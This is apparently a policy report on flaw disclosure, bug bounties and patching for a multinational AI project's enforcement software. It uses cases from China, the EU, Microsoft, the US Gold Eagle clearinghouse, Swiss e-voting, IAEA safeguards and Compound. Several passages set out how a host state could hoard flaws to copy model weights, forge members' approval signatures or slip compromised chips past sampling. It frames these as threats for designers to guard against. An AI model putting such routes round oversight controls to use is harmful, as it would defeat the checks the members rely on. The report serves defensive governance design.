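That reasoning assumes that the members have similar tools at the same time. Suppose one member's laboratories have a model that can find flaws the member's partners will miss for the next six months. Suppose also that, over those six months, the chance of use is 0.05, the chance of getting caught is 0.025 and the chance that a partner finds the flaw is 0.01. Keeping the flaw secret is then worth 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. The member could also report the flaw shortly before its partners received the better model and still collect the reward. Under Forethought's plan,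 this member would most likely be the United States, where Anthropic and Google are based.

The stockpiling game supports the same conclusion. If one state has an 80% chance of finding a flaw first and δ is between about 0.11 and 0.67, the only equilibrium is for that state to stockpile and the weaker one to report. If one country had better tools, it would become more secretive and its weaker partners would become more open.

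A secret flaw's short life is also less reassuring if using the flaw once, for example to copy the weights, does permanent harm. As in the example with skewed stakes, a state that expects to lose an exploit soon has a reason to use it sooner. AI searches for flaws could therefore leave fewer old flaws in national stockpiles but make a newly found one more dangerous.

On balance, AI weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret for years, provided that the members' tools stay roughly equal. The danger would be greatest just after one member gets a much better model. The project could shorten that period by using each new model to search the enforcement software for flaws on behalf of all members, before any member could use it privately. This would require the leading state to hand over its best model as soon as it worked, and its partners could not easily tell whether its agencies had already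 used the model to search the code.

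## Reporting rules in China and the EU, and governments told first

A treaty duty to report flaws would have some precedents, since laws in China and the European Union require companies to report certain flaws. These laws do not bind governments, and the reports go to authorities that may have their own uses for an unpatched flaw. A similar problem arose in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that they had told the US government about weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

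### China's 48-hour rule

China's internet regulator, industry ministry and police ministry issued the rule together in July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September. A company that learns of a flaw in a network product it supplies in China must report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days. The report must name the product and the affected versions, and describe how the flaw works and what harm it could do. Because the deadline runs from when the company learns of the flaw, the ministry will often receive this description before a patch exists. The ministry must then share it with a police-run notification centre and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to computer emergencies.

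The rule's stated purpose is to regulate how flaws are reported, repaired and published, and to prevent security risks. It also forbids organisations and individuals from using flaws in ways that endanger network security. Telling a ministry about flaws early makes defensive sense, because the ministry can then warn banks and power companies. But the rule does not explicitly forbid the state's intelligence services from using what companies report. It also bars researchers from sharing unpublished details with anyone abroad except the product's maker.

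The industry ministry soon penalised Alibaba's cloud division for not giving it early notice of a flaw. On 24 November 2021 one of the division's engineers followed ordinary coordinated disclosure by privately reporting a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging program used all over the world, to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry heard about the flaw from another organisation on 9 December, the day it became public, and suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months.

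The best evidence on whether Chinese intelligence uses the reports is about who can receive them. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that CNCERT/CC shares reports with partner organisations. These include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, as well as a company and a university with links to military hacking.

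Older evidence shows that the same intelligence ministry has treated flaws as a resource. It runs a separate national database of flaws, which the security company Recorded Future studied in 2017. Flaws usually appeared there sooner than in its American counterpart, after 13 days on average compared with 33, but some that Chinese hackers were using took much longer to appear. The next year, Recorded Future found that somebody had changed the publication dates of at least 267 entries, which hid the delays.

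Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting rule had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of zero-days. That judgement rests mainly on timing, and the hackers could also have become better at finding flaws themselves. It is reasonably well established that an intelligence service can receive the reports, but no one has publicly traced a particular flaw from a company's compulsory report to a Chinese attack.

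### Article 14 of the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to other devices. Its reporting duty, in Article 14, is narrower than China's because it applies only when a manufacturer learns that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in its product.

The manufacturer then has 24 hours to send an early warning, which can be just a notice that the problem exists and a list of the EU countries where the product is sold. Within 72 hours of learning about the flaw, it must describe the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and any steps users can take. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Article 14 sets the same first two deadlines for severe security incidents at the manufacturer.

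Manufacturers submit all of this through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each submission goes simultaneously to ENISA and a national response team, normally the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main base. That team must forward the report without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is available. In exceptional circumstances, for example at the manufacturer's request, it may delay forwarding on security grounds for as long as strictly necessary. It must then immediately tell ENISA why it is waiting and when it expects to share the report.

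In still rarer cases, ENISA itself gets only a summary. This can happen if the manufacturer indicates that attackers have exploited the flaw in only that one country, that sharing would harm the country's essential interests, or that spreading the details would create an imminent high risk. If ENISA sees a danger to the whole market, it can recommend sharing the full report but cannot order it. A single country can therefore be the only recipient of the full report for a while, which would be a problem for partners who suspect that country of wanting to use the flaw.

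The Act's reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in late June that ENISA had promised manuals for the platform that month but had not yet formally launched it. Any experience with the system covers less than three months, which is too short to judge how readily national teams use their power to delay.

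Neither Article 14 nor the article on the platform forbids intelligence use, and some European governments keep computer response teams inside their intelligence services. Spain's CCN-CERT, which protects public bodies, belongs to the National Intelligence Centre, although a separate team, INCIBE-CERT, works with companies and citizens. The separation between the reports and intelligence services therefore depends on how each country organises its agencies, though this does not show that European spies read the reports.

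### The experts' letter of October 2023

In an open letter of 3 October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, dozens of security experts warned that the 24-hour duty would give many government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws. Agencies might use the list for spying, they said, or hackers might steal it. They also feared that companies would be less willing to work with researchers if every report might require the companies to tell the state.

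They asked the EU to drop the requirement or change it. Under their changes, companies would have 72 hours to report a flaw after a fix became public, they would not have to report exploitation by researchers acting in good faith, and the law would explicitly forbid agencies from using or sharing the flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attack.

In the text the EU adopted, lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but moved most of the details to the 72-hour notification and let national teams delay sharing. They didn't include the ban on intelligence use. Supporters of early reporting also had a good argument that, because someone is already using the flaw in attacks, waiting for a patch leaves the victims uninformed while the attacks continue.

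The critics are still partly right to worry about how many people are told, because hundreds of officials knowing a flaw is different from one attacker knowing it. If each of 27 national teams had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking a report before the patch was ready, the chance of at least one leak would be about 24%. For nine members of a joint AI project, it would be about 9%. Sending details to fewer people therefore lowers the risk, even when every government has to be told.

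A joint project could not rely on the EU's trigger for reporting, which is active exploitation. A member saving a flaw for a crisis would have nothing to report until someone exploited it, and by then the weights might be gone. The Act also defines active exploitation as happening without the permission of the system's owner, so a host that broke the project's rules on machines it partly owned could argue that it had given itself permission.

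### Did Microsoft's partners leak the SharePoint flaws?

Even a company with no legal duty to tell governments may share details of flaws before it patches them. Since 2008, Microsoft has given selected security companies these details through its Active Protections Program, so that their products can recognise attacks by the time the patch comes out. In 2025, about a dozen or more of these companies were Chinese.

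That May, a researcher from Vietnam showed at a hacking contest in Berlin how to break into SharePoint, Microsoft software that organisations run on their own servers to store documents. Microsoft received the details and released patches on 8 July. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, the security company that ran the contest, said Microsoft had sent its partners information on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft later said it had seen the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July.

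The patches were incomplete, and attackers found a way round them. By late July researchers had counted more than 400 compromised organisations, including the US agency that looks after nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and linked two of them to the state. China denied involvement.

The dates of the attacks and the patches are well established, but a leak from the partner programme is only a suspicion. Bloomberg reported on 25 July that Microsoft was examining the possibility, and Childs thought there must have been a leak. Microsoft has not publicly identified a culprit. The attackers might have found the flaws themselves or learned of them another way. ProPublica reported that Microsoft employed engineers in China to maintain SharePoint, but it had no evidence that they played any part in the attack.

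Microsoft had already expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, from the programme in 2012 for breaking its confidentiality agreement after details of a Windows flaw leaked.

In August 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it had restricted access for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Those companies would no longer receive sample attack code in advance, only a general written description at the same time as the patch. This let Microsoft act on a legal risk without proving that any one partner had done wrong. A joint AI project could not easily copy this, because a member cut off from warnings would have to trust its rivals to tell it when its own data centre was in danger.

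### Gold Eagle and the missing limit on offensive use

The United States prefers voluntary reporting. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and on 14 July the government launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the order called for, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

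Gold Eagle collects flaws that AI models have found, checks them and removes duplicates. It then sends them to software makers through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for disclosure, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It also tries to stop companies duplicating each other's scans of the same code, and helps distribute patches. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government had oversold the programme, though it might help organisations decide what to patch first.

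The White House (2026) presented Gold Eagle as a way to defend infrastructure and patch flaws faster, but its announcement did not include a promise that agencies would refrain from using a reported flaw before the patch is released. The executive order required the Treasury to consult several officials, including the NSA director, in forming the clearinghouse, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. That consultation does not mean the director will see every report, and the agreements with participating companies may contain limits not mentioned in the announcement.

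The existing American review would not necessarily fill the gap. The 2017 charter does not require agencies to review a flaw that its maker already knows about. If Gold Eagle told a maker about a flaw and the patch took a month, the charter apparently would not stop an agency from exploiting the flaw during that month. This is an inference from the charter's wording, and other classified rules might prevent the agency from doing so. *Policy Pulse* reported in June that the national cyber director's office was working on a separate framework for sensitive AI findings that could be used for both defence and attack.

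### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users have to switch to different algorithms and can't just fix the code. The companies recommend the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms.

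The US government heard about the discoveries first, but the exact date is secret. Talks had been going on since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, that they were advancing faster than expected on mathematics that might help break encryption. The companies may have made the particular discoveries after the talks began. They say they reported them promptly, but outsiders cannot check because the companies are withholding the discovery dates.

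The government then asked the companies to pause this work. Anonymous sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, said that Anthropic has held back since October and Google since November, and that OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei, however, found it unclear whether every company had complied.

Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels before 3 December. On that day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and he referred to the NSA any questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

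Some other companies also knew early. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as writing that "we were briefed on something". On 2 December, Cloudflare, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle publicly backed the government's call for faster upgrades, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Their support does not show that all eight had seen the findings.

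The public first heard on 2 December, when American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move at once. Two days before the announcement, Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on some of the newer standards. Even specialists struggled to tell how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The two companies did not publicly confirm that they had made the discoveries until 5 December.

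There were good reasons to tell the government first. The NSA has the expertise to judge such a discovery, and wider disclosure might have helped criminals or foreign states long before anyone could replace the algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, and Britain has kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems to new algorithms by the end of 2030.

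But the NSA also breaks codes. It has warned that adversaries are storing encrypted messages to read later, and a weakness in the encryption could be just as useful to the NSA for reading messages it has intercepted. There is no public evidence that it has used the findings this way, but its partners have no way to check. It would also have years to exploit the weakness before everyone upgrades.

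Telling the government first may become a rule. The NSA is considering requiring a first look at any significant code-breaking result from AI, and American security clearances for people doing sensitive work of this kind, according to The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the government is right to decide who sees such work and when.

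In a joint AI project, learning of a flaw before the other members could be more useful than intercepting their messages, because only the mathematics behind digital signatures stops one member from forging another's approval. Suppose an American laboratory found a weakness in the project's signature scheme, and the NSA learned of it a month before the other members. If the weakness was practical, the United States could in principle forge five partners' signatures, add its own and approve anything it wanted. Nobody has said publicly whether the December findings affect signatures. The project could protect itself by requiring every approval to carry two signatures based on different mathematics, so a forger would have to break both.

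### What a joint duty to report would need

All these rules and programmes deal with companies, so their lessons for a duty between governments have to be inferred. The most obvious is that all members should be told of a flaw at the same time. In the December case, Britain depended on the United States to pass on the news, and a member of a joint project in that position could not know how long its partner had waited.

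The EU's staged reports suggest a better way to notify all members simultaneously than sending everyone the full details at once. The finder could first send all members a short warning that names the function at risk and the machines to switch off. If the flaw exposed the decrypted weights, for example, hosts would shut down the affected machines and inspectors from other members would confirm the shutdown on site. A few named engineers in each country would receive the full description only after that confirmation. This would remove much of the danger in telling eight potential attackers about the flaw. It would also let any member stop the project for a day with a false alarm, so the members would need to agree in advance on how to check a warning and what to do about repeated false ones.

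The deadline should start when any agency or contractor of a member learns of the flaw, not when its ministers do. The treaty would also have to take priority over national rules that let somebody else see the flaw earlier, which could include an American first-look requirement or, if China were a member, its 48-hour rule. If a chipmaker sold the project a product that was also on the EU market, Article 14 could require the chipmaker to report an exploited flaw to European authorities within 24 hours, whatever the members had agreed.

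A ban on offensive use is hard to draft because the enforcement software would probably run on chips that other people also buy. An American agency that found a flaw in such a chip might promise never to use it against the project, but still want to use it against a Chinese data centre. If the ban covered only use against the project, the agency would have a reason to keep the flaw from the chip's maker, and the project's own machines would stay exposed. A ban on any use before the flaw is patched would protect the project better, but some members would be reluctant to give up the intelligence they could gain from it. Either ban should also cover passing the flaw to an ally, because flaws passed that way can escape review under the British and American processes.

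Compliance with the ban would be hard to verify, but a member found to have concealed a flaw could not defend itself by saying that its national process had allowed it.

The members would also need a shared record of who learned what, and when. Each report could go into a log that every member keeps a copy of and nobody can alter unnoticed, and each recipient would sign for the version it received. After a leak, the log can narrow the list of suspects but may not identify the source. In the SharePoint case, Microsoft knew when it had notified its partners, but it still has not publicly shown whether one of them leaked. A recipient could also pass on the idea of an attack in conversation, which would leave no copy to trace.

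The record would be weakest on the date of discovery, which a member hoarding flaws would lie about. AI may help a little, because when a model searches code for flaws, the computer running it can record exactly when the model first described one. If members agreed to search the enforcement software only on systems that keep such records and let partners inspect them, partners could check a member's claim to have reported a flaw promptly, though an agency could still run the same search in private on its own machines.

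## Bug bounties and state testing: Swiss e-voting and nuclear safeguards equipment

A duty to report flaws depends on the honesty of agencies that can search the code in private. A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay people who report flaws, depends less on their honesty because outsiders can claim the money whether or not a government wants the flaw disclosed. Switzerland has used one since 2021 for an online voting system that two levels of government jointly control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) instead relies on states to find weaknesses in its monitoring equipment, including states that the equipment will monitor.

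### The voting flaws that certification missed

Switzerland has allowed trials of online voting since 2004. Its 26 cantons, or states, decide whether to take part, and by 2022 they had held more than 300 trials, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022). Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, supplied one of the two systems in use. In February 2019 it released the source code of a new version and invited hackers to attack a test copy. The Canton of Fribourg defended the public test, arguing that criminals could look for flaws anyway and that the test also let well-meaning people examine the system.

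Within weeks the cryptographers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found a critical flaw in the code. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni found the same flaw independently. Before the count, the system shuffles the encrypted votes so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter, and it produces a mathematical proof that the shuffle changed no votes. The proof is reliable only if nobody knows a hidden relation between certain numbers. The code let the computer that did the shuffling choose those numbers, so whoever controlled it could have replaced votes and still produced a proof that passed every check. Dual_EC_DRBG had a similar weakness, though a programming mistake could explain the Swiss flaw.

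Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system* reported that Lewis and her colleagues soon found a second flaw, which also undermined the auditors' ability to check the count. A third flaw, in the version that four cantons were already using, weakened the check that lets voters confirm that the system has registered their vote correctly. According to Swissinfo, nothing indicated that anyone had used the flaws to manipulate earlier ballots. The cantons could not use the system in the May 2019 votes, and Swissinfo's *Swiss Post rolls out more secure version of e-voting platform* reports that Swiss Post abandoned it in July.

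Accredited examiners had certified the system without noticing these problems, and most of their work had been commissioned by the cantons or the operator itself. The Federal Chancellery concluded that the old reviews had not been effective, and the federal government now commissions most examinations itself. For a joint AI project, the more important lesson may be that publishing the code worked well. Three groups of researchers found the same critical flaw soon after the code became available, without needing access to a voting server.

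### A standing bounty of up to €230,000

Swiss Post began its second attempt at e-voting in 2021 with a private bug bounty. It invited more than 1,500 specialists, who sent in 39 reports. Swiss Post confirmed nine and paid €49,450. The programme opened to the public that September, and federal rules have required such a programme since July 2022. Basel-Stadt, St. Gallen and Thurgau received permission to resume online voting in June 2023, according to SwissCommunity's *New e-voting trials for the votes of June 2023* (2023).

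The largest rewards, from €70,000 to €230,000, are for manipulating votes in a way that neither the voters nor the system can detect. If auditors could still detect the manipulation, the reward is €50,000 to €70,000. Other critical flaws in the source code earn up to €50,000. Swiss Post pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only if they found it in the latest published version and reported it as soon as possible.

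Dauner (2026), in *Ensuring greater security*, reports that Swiss Post had paid about €246,000 in bounties by July 2026 and that nobody had found a critical flaw. The largest single reward shown on the bounty platform in March 2026 was €40,000. The latest public attack on the test system ran from 6 to 24 July 2026. The one high-severity finding could have made the voting server unavailable but didn't endanger the votes, according to Dauner (2026) in *Hacker test passed*.

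| Period | Reports | Result | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private programme, 2021 | 39 | 9 confirmed | €49,450 |
| September to December 2021 | 18 | 8 or more rewarded | At least €27,250 |
| July to September 2025, without the public attack test | 103 | 84 rejected, 14 still under review | €4,500 |
| Public attack test, July 2026 | 85 | 6 confirmed | About CHF 38,000 |

The absence of critical findings is encouraging, but it could mean either that the system has no critical flaws or that the people looking are too few or not skilled enough to find them. The fall in useful reports is also hard to interpret. In late 2021, Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2021* (2021) recorded rewards for at least eight of 18 reports. In the third quarter of 2025, Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) recorded only five reports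 about real problems in the code. The easy flaws may already have been fixed, but the remaining reports still take time to read. Handling such reports would be a heavier burden for a joint AI project if each credible warning might require it to switch off machines.

Some of the exclusions would also be unsuitable for such a project. The Swiss bounty doesn't cover physical attacks, deception of staff or attacks that work only if all four of the system's independent control computers are compromised. Those limits make sense for a programme aimed at outside hackers. In a joint AI project, the most likely attacker is a member that owns the building and employs the staff, so the same exclusions would leave out some of that attacker's best methods.

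A bounty also can't show that people will operate the system correctly. In 2026 Basel-Stadt could not count around 2,000 electronic votes and suspended its e-voting trial, Swissinfo reported. Prosecutors had an initial suspicion of electoral fraud.

### How the cantons and the federal government approve a change

The cantons choose and buy the voting system, and they must decrypt and count the votes themselves. The federal government sets the security rules. A canton needs a basic licence from the Federal Council, the national cabinet. The licence normally covers several ballots, but the Federal Chancellery's *Ordinance on Political Rights* also requires the canton to request authorisation before each one. Neither level can therefore run an online vote alone, and either can stop one.

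A canton that relies on an earlier examination must declare every change to the system since then and show that the changes are minor and don't increase the risk. The Federal Chancellery's ordinance on electronic voting (*Verordnung der BK über die elektronische Stimmabgabe*) requires a new examination after any change to the cryptographic protocol or to the code that the proofs of a correct count depend on. Patches to the operating system need no new examination if the product still meets the best standards, but they do need advance approval. When the operator compiles and installs the voting software, at least two witnesses from different institutions, or a technical proof, must confirm that it matches the published code.

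The examination rules contain no exception for urgent repairs. A canton can ask for relief from an individual requirement in exceptional cases, but the Federal Chancellery's example concerns elections in which voters write in names, so it is unclear whether an emergency patch would qualify. The authorities can avoid a rushed repair by switching off online voting, as they did in May 2019, because citizens can still vote by post or in person. They usually have months between ballots to examine the new code.

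A joint AI project could copy the division between a slow route for code that enforces the members' decisions and a quicker one for ordinary components. But a harmful change to an operating system can defeat the program running on it, so the quicker route would need its own safeguards. Switching everything off would disrupt the project more than it disrupts a canton, which can fall back on postal voting. The cantons and the federal government have little reason to exploit flaws against each other, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how rival states would behave.

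### Nuclear inspectors and the states that test their equipment

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can't stay at every site, so they leave cameras that record what happens between visits and seals that show whether somebody has opened a container. The equipment spends months in a building that the inspected country controls, much as enforcement software would run in a host's data centre.

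Before the IAEA authorises this kind of equipment for inspections, specialists who did not design it look for ways to deceive it. The agency depends on about 20 states and the European Commission for much of its technical support, and their laboratories both develop devices and assess them for weaknesses. Some of these states, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, have accepted inspections of all their nuclear material. Germany and the United States together supported the development of a recent generation of the agency's cameras, so Germany helped create equipment that could be used to monitor it.

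This is useful because few organisations outside governments have the necessary skills and facilities. It also creates a conflict of interest, because a laboratory could leave a weakness out of its report and its government could exploit it years later at one of its own sites. Even a laboratory that reports everything learns how the device works and where it was once weak.

Several practices limit the danger. The IAEA decides for itself whether to authorise a device, and it can have one country's design assessed in another. It keeps detailed findings confidential. It checks digital signatures on camera images and takes back traditional metal seals so that staff can compare each one with a record made before use. For material that is hard to measure again, such as spent fuel in a sealed cask, it can use two devices that work independently and do not share a weakness, so a state that hid a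 flaw in one would still have to defeat the other.

Because the findings are confidential, outsiders can judge the procedure much better than its results. No state is publicly known to have helped test a device and then secretly used a flaw it found, but a successful case would probably stay unknown. Roger Johnston, a physicist who led a team testing seals at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reported that the team could defeat every type it examined, usually with simple tools. Many were ordinary commercial seals, so this doesn't show how well the IAEA's own equipment would do, but it suggests that a device that passes one assessment may still have weaknesses a better team would find.

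If inspectors doubt a seal, they can often measure the nuclear material again to find out whether any is missing. A later check of stored model weights would not reveal a theft, because a host that copies the weights leaves the originals in place. The case for having several independent testers is therefore stronger for AI enforcement software than for seals.

### Open designs and rewards for intelligence agencies

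Aarne and Petrie want both the public and states to test flexHEG, the AI chip that accepts only jointly approved updates. They would publish the chip's design and the procedures for overseeing its manufacture, and offer public bounties for flaws in either. Independent researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack. This public testing would supplement the rewarded attacks by intelligence agencies mentioned earlier.

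Aarne and Petrie argue that publishing the details of physical defences would mainly add independent reviewers, because the main attackers would be the participating states, which would know the details anyway. Publication would also help outside attackers. Switzerland's experience in 2019 supports their argument, at least for source code.

They also propose to take apart and examine about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A single compromised device might be enough to steal the weights, and the chance of catching it would be 0.1%. Random sampling is therefore much better at preventing a host from freeing a whole data centre than at preventing a single theft.

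Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance with rules on AI, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. They expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until research advances substantially, so they call for red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to defeat a system. They suggest companies, intelligence agencies or a contest run by NIST as possible testers. They don't specify that the testers should come from several countries, but in a joint project the testers probably would have to, because members would have little reason to trust one government's agency if it reported finding no flaws.

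Paying an intelligence agency for a successful attack gives it some reason to look for flaws, but it doesn't solve the IAEA's problem. An agency could report three modest flaws, collect three rewards and look cooperative while keeping its best one secret. Giving the same version to agencies from rival blocs would make withholding a flaw riskier, since either agency might report what the other had kept back.

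### Can a cash prize compete with a state's interest?

A government that could take sole control of an advanced AI system would hardly give that up for €230,000. Even private buyers can pay far more. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for tools to break into phones.

In the earlier seven-member example, when partners had a 2% chance of finding a flaw, keeping it was worth 6 to the member and reporting it earned 2. If the flaw's full value of 100 stood for €1 billion, the reward would have to reach €60 million, about 260 times Swiss Post's maximum, to match the value of keeping the flaw. A project with a budget in the tens of billions could afford that, but the money would go to a national treasury, and the agency that gave up the flaw might get nothing.

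A bounty may do more by encouraging outsiders to look for flaws. If an outsider reports the flaw first, the member can no longer use it or collect the reward for reporting it. In the same example, possible use is worth 10 and the risk from partners reduces that by 2, which leaves 8 before an expected penalty of 2. If q is the chance that an outsider reports the flaw in time, keeping it secret is worth 8(1 − q) − 2. That falls to 2, the reward for reporting, when q reaches 50%.

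About 700 researchers, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding the flaw, would be needed for a 50% chance that at least one finds it. That would be hard to achieve. Swiss Post invited more than twice as many specialists in 2021 and received only 39 reports, and researchers who use the same AI model may all miss the same flaw. A party hoarding a flaw might also exploit it sooner if it fears that an outsider will report it. The bounty would therefore work best before the software goes into service, when nobody can yet steal anything by exploiting a flaw.

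Insiders could make a larger difference. If 30 people in an agency know about a hoarded flaw and a large reward gives each a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. An outsider's report only leads to a patch, while an insider may also prove that the agency hid the flaw. If insiders can prove this, the agency's overall chance of getting caught would rise from 5% to about 30%, and its expected penalty from 2 to about 12, which is more than the possible use of the flaw is worth.

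These figures are invented, and the real chance may be much lower. An intelligence officer who reported a secret flaw could go to prison, and people who knew about Crypto AG mostly kept quiet for decades, although nobody was offering them a reward. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their six methods but think how well these work depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Contractors and engineers may be easier to persuade than intelligence officers, especially if the project can offer legal help and a new home abroad.

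Rewards can also tempt insiders to create flaws. A programmer could add a subtle mistake, tell a friend where to find it and share the payment. The Swiss ordinance would help prevent this by requiring a record of who developed each security-relevant part and approval from somebody else before the part goes into the system. A joint project could also refuse to pay anyone connected with the flawed part's developer, though it might not discover the connection.

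### Designing a joint bounty

No group of states is publicly known to run a bug bounty on software that restrains its own members, so the arrangements below are inferred from these cases.

The members could fund the rewards from the common budget, in fixed shares paid in advance, so that no government could block an embarrassing payment. The 2019 Swiss test is a modest precedent, since the federal government and the cantons contributed CHF 250,000 to it. Swiss Post, however, both rates the severity of each flaw and pays the reward, which gives it a reason to choose a lower category. Having to publish its assessments limits that temptation. A joint project could go further and leave the rating to a panel on which no member has a majority.

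Who reads the reports matters even more. Swiss rules let a canton, the system's operator or an outside company receive them. If the operator of a joint AI project were also a host, it might be the party most able to exploit an unpatched flaw. The finder could instead encrypt the report so that any three of nine engineers, one from each member, could open it together. They would then follow the staged warning procedure proposed earlier. Requiring three engineers would prevent any one member from reading a report alone, and one engineer's absence would not delay it. Three engineers who colluded could still read it in secret.

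A finder who worries that a recipient will claim the discovery can add a long random number to the report, compute a fingerprint of the whole, and enter the fingerprint in the members' shared log. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the flaw. When the finder later produces the report and the number, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the report existed when the fingerprint was logged.

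A hoarder could abuse this by registering a flaw's fingerprint, using the flaw in secret and submitting the full report only when somebody else found the same flaw. The rules should require the full report within, say, 24 hours of the fingerprint's registration, and treat a late report as evidence of hoarding.

A more ambitious method is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. A finder could prove that some input makes the approved program do something forbidden, without disclosing the input. Researchers have built such proofs for known flaws, including Heartbleed. The proofs still take a lot of computation for large programs, but the enforcement software could be small. The main benefit for a joint project might come in an emergency, when members could confirm that a flaw was real before they received enough detail to exploit it. The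 proof would not show that the proposed patch was made in good faith.

Finders also need legal protection in every member state. Swiss Post treats research within its rules as authorised access under Swiss criminal law, and it will file a complaint only if somebody uses the code commercially or in a live system. The federal rules also let people download the code anonymously. But Swiss Post can't bind foreign prosecutors. If a third party takes legal action against a finder, Swiss Post promises only to tell the authorities that the finder followed the rules. Members of a joint project would have to write the protection into their own laws, with an exemption from any national reporting rules that conflict with it. Governments would probably accept this for independent researchers but find it much harder to protect their own intelligence officers, whose reports could be the most valuable.

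## Compound and Solana: fixing a flaw in public and in secret

After someone reports a flaw, the members of a joint project still have to approve and install the repair. Compound, a cryptocurrency lending system, publishes every proposed code change and puts it to a vote, so voters can read what they are approving, but the process takes a week. On Solana, a blockchain, developers have several times given an urgent patch privately to the people who run the network's computers and explained it to everyone else afterwards. These operators acted within about a day, mostly on trust.

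### Compound's faulty update of September 2021

Compound is a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that lets some users deposit cryptocurrency to earn interest and others borrow it. Deposits stood at $18.5 billion in October 2021, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). Compound also rewards its users with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the code in proportion to how much they own.

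Voters have two days to examine a proposal and then three days to vote on it. If it passes, a timelock, which is a delay enforced by code, holds it for another two days before it takes effect, during which users who dislike the change can withdraw their money. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) explains that the company behind Compound wanted to give up control and to prevent anyone from rushing through malicious code.

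Proposal 62 was supposed to let voters set different reward rates for lenders and borrowers. Several members of the community checked it, it passed by 729,781 votes to none, and it took effect on 29 September 2021. But the new code credited some long-standing users with far more COMP than they had earned, and they could start claiming it at about 22:20 UTC that day. Rekt's *Overcompensated* traces the error to two places where the programmer had typed ">" instead of ">=". Bloomberg's *DeFi Platform's Mistaken Token Giveaway Climbs to $160 Million* reported that nobody, including the company, could pause the payments.

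Within hours, a member of the community submitted Proposal 63, which would have switched off the rewards temporarily but could not take effect for seven days. Other systems, such as the investment service Yearn, claimed COMP automatically as part of their own transactions, and the proposal would have made those transactions fail. A committee at Index Coop, which runs cryptocurrency index funds, voted three to one against the proposal, with one abstention. One member explained in Index Coop's *COMP-63 & COMP-64* that most of the COMP had already gone and that nobody knew how much damage the shutdown would do elsewhere.

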